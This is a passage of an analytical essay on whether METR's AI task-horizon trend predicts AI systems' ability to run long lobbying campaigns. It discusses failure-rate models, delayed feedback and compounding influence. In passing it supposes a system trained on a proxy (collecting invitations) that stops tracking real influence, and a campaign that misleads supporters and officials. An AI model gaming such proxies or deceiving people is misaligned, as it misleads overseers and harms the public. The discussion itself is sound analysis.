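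Campaigners also have to choose which goals to pursue. OpenAI's researchers still consider themselves better than AI at choosing promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). One of them doubted this advantage would last long. The assumption is therefore plausible for a campaign's drafting work but unproven for choosing its goals.

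*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports that working time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed on METR's own tasks, but working time is a poor guide to difficulty in a campaign. Persuading a hostile committee chair to hold a meeting may take ten minutes of work and be the hardest step, while a 40-hour summary of injury data may be routine.

Cotra explains on the blog Planned Obsolescence that one of her colleagues at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. This makes sense for software projects that a team can divide up. For the window-cord rule, it would give more than nine years regardless of the team's size, mostly because of waiting. Calendar time would therefore overstate the difficulty of the campaign's work, though working hours could understate how hard the campaign was to win.

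Results come late in a campaign, so feedback is scarce and reinforcement learning is harder to apply. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents, finds that a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Researchers respond by scoring the steps along the way. The survey warns that training and evaluation may then share the same mistaken idea of progress. If a developer trained a system to collect repeat invitations and an evaluator also counted invitations, neither would notice if the invitations stopped leading to influence.

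The assumption about other people's responses is the least likely to hold. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real work. None of the tasks in the original study involved other autonomous agents, and very few penalized mistakes. METR expected tasks to be harder when they involved coordinating or competing with others. An official who receives 500 letters from one group may stop reading them, whereas a program that checks code treats every attempt the same way. Opponents also have more reason to respond when a campaign starts to succeed.

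### Earlier definitions of a long task

Cotra made delayed feedback central to her 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the economy. She defined a task's "effective horizon length" as how much data a model must process, on average, before anyone can tell whether a small change to the model improved or worsened its performance. She measured this in subjective seconds, roughly the time a person would need to take in the same data.

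A long task can have a short effective horizon. For example, a language model that learns to write novels by predicting the next word gets feedback on every word. In Cotra's model, the computation needed for training grows in proportion to the effective horizon, so lengthening the horizon from one minute to one year multiplies the computation by more than 500,000.

Suppose a lobbying group wants to know whether a new strategy raises its chance of winning from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it would need about 1,560 completed campaigns with each strategy. If each campaign takes 200 hours of work, the effective horizon is far longer than 200 hours. A good early indicator could shorten that horizon, but someone would first have to show that the indicator predicted campaign results.

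The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a different measure in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He defines a "t-AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time $t$ for each task. A one-day AGI might negotiate a business deal better than an expert could in a day, and a one-month AGI might carry out a medium-term plan, such as founding a company. Because the definition covers most cognitive tasks, a system that excelled only at software tasks wouldn't qualify, however long its METR horizon.

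Ngo's definition doesn't specify whether $t$ is working time or calendar time, and the campaign needs both. An expert who works 200 hours over five weeks can't win a five-year campaign, so beating that expert would prove little. If the expert's 200 hours are spread over five years, the comparison is fair, but the evaluator has to wait five years for the result.

### The case for extending the trend

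If the time-horizon trend mainly reflects improvement at planning and tracking long sequences of steps, some of that improvement should carry over to campaigns. Even if horizons for political work are much shorter today, they could still reach software's current level. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, political work would lag software by about two years. This assumes that both horizons grow at the same rate, but Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real research is widening.

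Horizons may also grow faster than exponentially. A system as generally capable as people might be able to do tasks of any length, which would make its horizon infinite. A quantity that doubles at a fixed rate never becomes infinite, so the doublings would have to speed up before such a system existed. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, starting at 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a working year after 16 months instead of 20, and become infinite after 36. Kwa thinks the general argument is good but warns that forecasts depend heavily on the exact speed-up. In one model, changing that assumption moves the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer between 2028 and 2050.

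There is some recent evidence of a speed-up. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI). METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on easily measured tasks, and that AI assistance explained about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

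The strongest argument for extension is that AI systems may not need long horizons. Cotra observes in Planned Obsolescence that people can hardly divide up a one-hour debugging job but nearly always divide up a project that takes years. If every long project is a collection of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the work.

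By this argument, current systems may already have long enough horizons for the 200-hour campaign, which consists of reports, letters and meetings spread over five years. Cotra doubts that splitting will work completely, because people on large projects benefit from understanding the whole. She suggests that it might take two months to divide a six-month project into parts that workers could do without that understanding. In a campaign, the copies would also have to avoid making conflicting promises to the same official.

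### Does failure arrive at a constant rate?

Splitting the work doesn't remove the risk that one bad step will ruin the rest. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. If $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,t/h}.$$

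An agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete 50% of 40-hour tasks, 25% of 80-hour tasks and 3% of 200-hour tasks. Dividing a 200-hour task into five 40-hour stages wouldn't help, because the agent would have a 50% chance of completing each stage and so still a 3% chance of completing all five. If a manager agent caught every failure and each stage allowed one independent retry, the chance of completing each stage would rise to 75%, and the chance of completing all five to 24%.

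Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who found that every model's failure rate fell as a task went on. Hamilton's version adds a number $k$ to the formula:

$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,(t/h)^k}.$$

A $k$ of 1 gives the constant rate, and a smaller $k$ means that failures happen mostly near the start. Hamilton estimated a $k$ of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The formula gives these chances of completing a 200-hour task:

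| Failure rate | With a 40-hour horizon | With a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant ($k = 1$) | 3% | 93% |
| Falls as it does for AI agents ($k = 0.6$) | 16% | 84% |
| Falls as it does for people ($k = 0.37$) | 28% | 74% |

Two actors with the same horizon can therefore have very different chances on a long task. METR's curve fits the data only slightly better than Hamilton's, so the evidence doesn't settle which to use for tasks much longer or shorter than the horizon.

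The constant-rate model assumes that steps fail independently, which fits institutional influence poorly. One hostile official can cause several steps to fail together. A lie discovered in year four can undo trust earned in year one, whereas in Ord's model a completed step stays completed. The failure rate might fall as a group builds a good record, or rise as it makes enemies. Some failures also aren't final. For example, stock blinds became safer even though the window-cord rule never took effect.

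Ord's half-life also uses the wrong measure of time for a campaign. As Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* explains, it measures the time a person would need for the task, not clock time. A year of waiting therefore adds no risk in this model, although a sympathetic official could retire during that year. If events outside the campaigner's control have a 10% chance of ending the campaign each year, its chance of surviving five years is $0.9^5$, or 59%. With a constant failure rate, raising the system's horizon from 40 to 2,000 hours would then raise the overall chance of success from about 2% to 55%, but no further increase in the horizon could raise it above 59%.

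### Objections and replies

Kwa objects that METR's tasks leave out collaboration. OpenAI's agents already work for real researchers, and their success rates are rising too, so someone could argue that the trend still extends to institutional influence. But those researchers want the agents to succeed, so the rising rates don't show how agents would do in a campaign that has opponents.

Epoch AI argues that many jobs need far more than 50% reliability. By its rough calculation, requiring 99% success shortens the horizon about a hundredfold, which would reduce 40 hours to 24 minutes. The 99% horizon on Hamilton's curve is a twentieth as long as on METR's, which would reduce the 24 minutes to little more than a minute. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

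The right success rate to require depends on what counts as failure. Human campaigners lose often, so an AI system that won half of its campaigns could be very influential. But a group that gave officials false figures half the time would soon lose access to them. An evaluator should therefore accept a modest win rate but require very high accuracy.

Epoch AI also notes that real tasks are hard to separate from their context. An AI system can write a polished email, but it may not know what two people agreed in the corridor or whether its user wants the job on offer. More access to calendars and recorded conversations would help but raise privacy problems. Lobbyists would probably find it particularly hard to get permission to record private meetings with officials.

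*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that people and institutions adopt new technology slowly, so impressive abilities take a long time to change the world. It also predicts that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on METR's new open-ended tasks.

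Adoption can be fast. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the daily work done by agents at OpenAI rose from half an eight-hour workday per researcher to 5.7 workdays. An AI company is an unusually willing adopter, but a lobbying group could also start using agents without waiting for courts or agencies to do so. AI systems have already outperformed elite debaters and professional canvassers at persuasion, but those experiments hardly tested whether AI can persuade people to act against their interests.

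### How a 2% lead can double

The objections so far suggest that a projection would overstate influence. But a short test can also understate it if influence compounds, meaning that existing supporters help recruit new ones. Suppose two campaigns each start with 100 supporting organisations, and one grows by 7% a month and the other by 5%. After one month they have 107 and 105 supporters, a difference of about 2%. After 36 months they have 1,142 and 579.

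A one-month test might not even show which campaign gains supporters faster. If supporters join independently and at random, the slower campaign would gain more in almost a quarter of such tests.

Growth can't continue at these rates forever. In the last column below, only 1,000 organisations could ever support each campaign, and growth slows as fewer of them remain to be recruited:

| Months | Faster campaign | Slower campaign | Ratio without a limit | Ratio with a limit of 1,000 |
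|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 | 105 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 12 | 225 | 180 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 36 | 1,142 | 579 | 1.97 | 1.43 |
| 60 | 5,795 | 1,868 | 3.10 | 1.28 |
| 120 | 335,800 | 34,900 | 9.62 | 1.02 |

With the limit, the faster campaign's lead peaks after about three years and then shrinks, because both campaigns run out of organisations to recruit. After ten years the lead is back to about 2%. An evaluator who measured only the start and the end would miss the middle years, when the faster campaign could have won a vote.

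Rivals can stop the gap from widening much earlier. If the slower campaign adopts the same AI system after a year and also grows by 7% a month, the ratio stays at 1.25, and the faster campaign gains no further advantage from having been first.

Backlash can put the faster-growing campaign behind its rival. Suppose it reaches 507 supporters after two years, and then a newspaper reveals that it has been misleading them. Half leave, and growth falls to 3% a month. A year later the campaign has about 362 supporters, while its rival has 579. The tactics that produced the faster growth might also have made the scandal more likely.

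These growth rates are invented, and compounding was much weaker in the petition experiments. Before using a compounding forecast, an evaluator would need to check that new supporters recruit others and that the growth rate lasts more than a few months.

### Skill, speed and amount

A forecaster could use the time-horizon trend to predict how skilled an AI system will be, how quickly it will gain influence, or how much influence it will gain, but evidence for one of these predictions doesn't establish the others.

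The task-horizon trend is reasonable evidence about future skill at research, planning and drafting when someone can check the result. To test whether it extends to political work, evaluators could give successive models the same long policy assignments and ask experienced officials to judge the results without knowing which model produced each one. If the models improved at a similar rate on some kinds of work, that would support extending the trend to those kinds. Work that depends on relationships would need a separate test.

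Skill has only a limited effect on speed when most of the time is spent waiting. An AI system might still help a group gain influence sooner by finding a faster court or answering a request before rivals do. To measure this, researchers would need the dates of each step in campaigns with and without AI, including abandoned campaigns.

A group can use AI to run more campaigns at once, so its influence can change even if each campaign takes just as long. If its opponents do the same, both sides may become more skilled without either gaining influence. Evaluators would therefore have to compare the institutions' final decisions and record which AI systems the opponents used.
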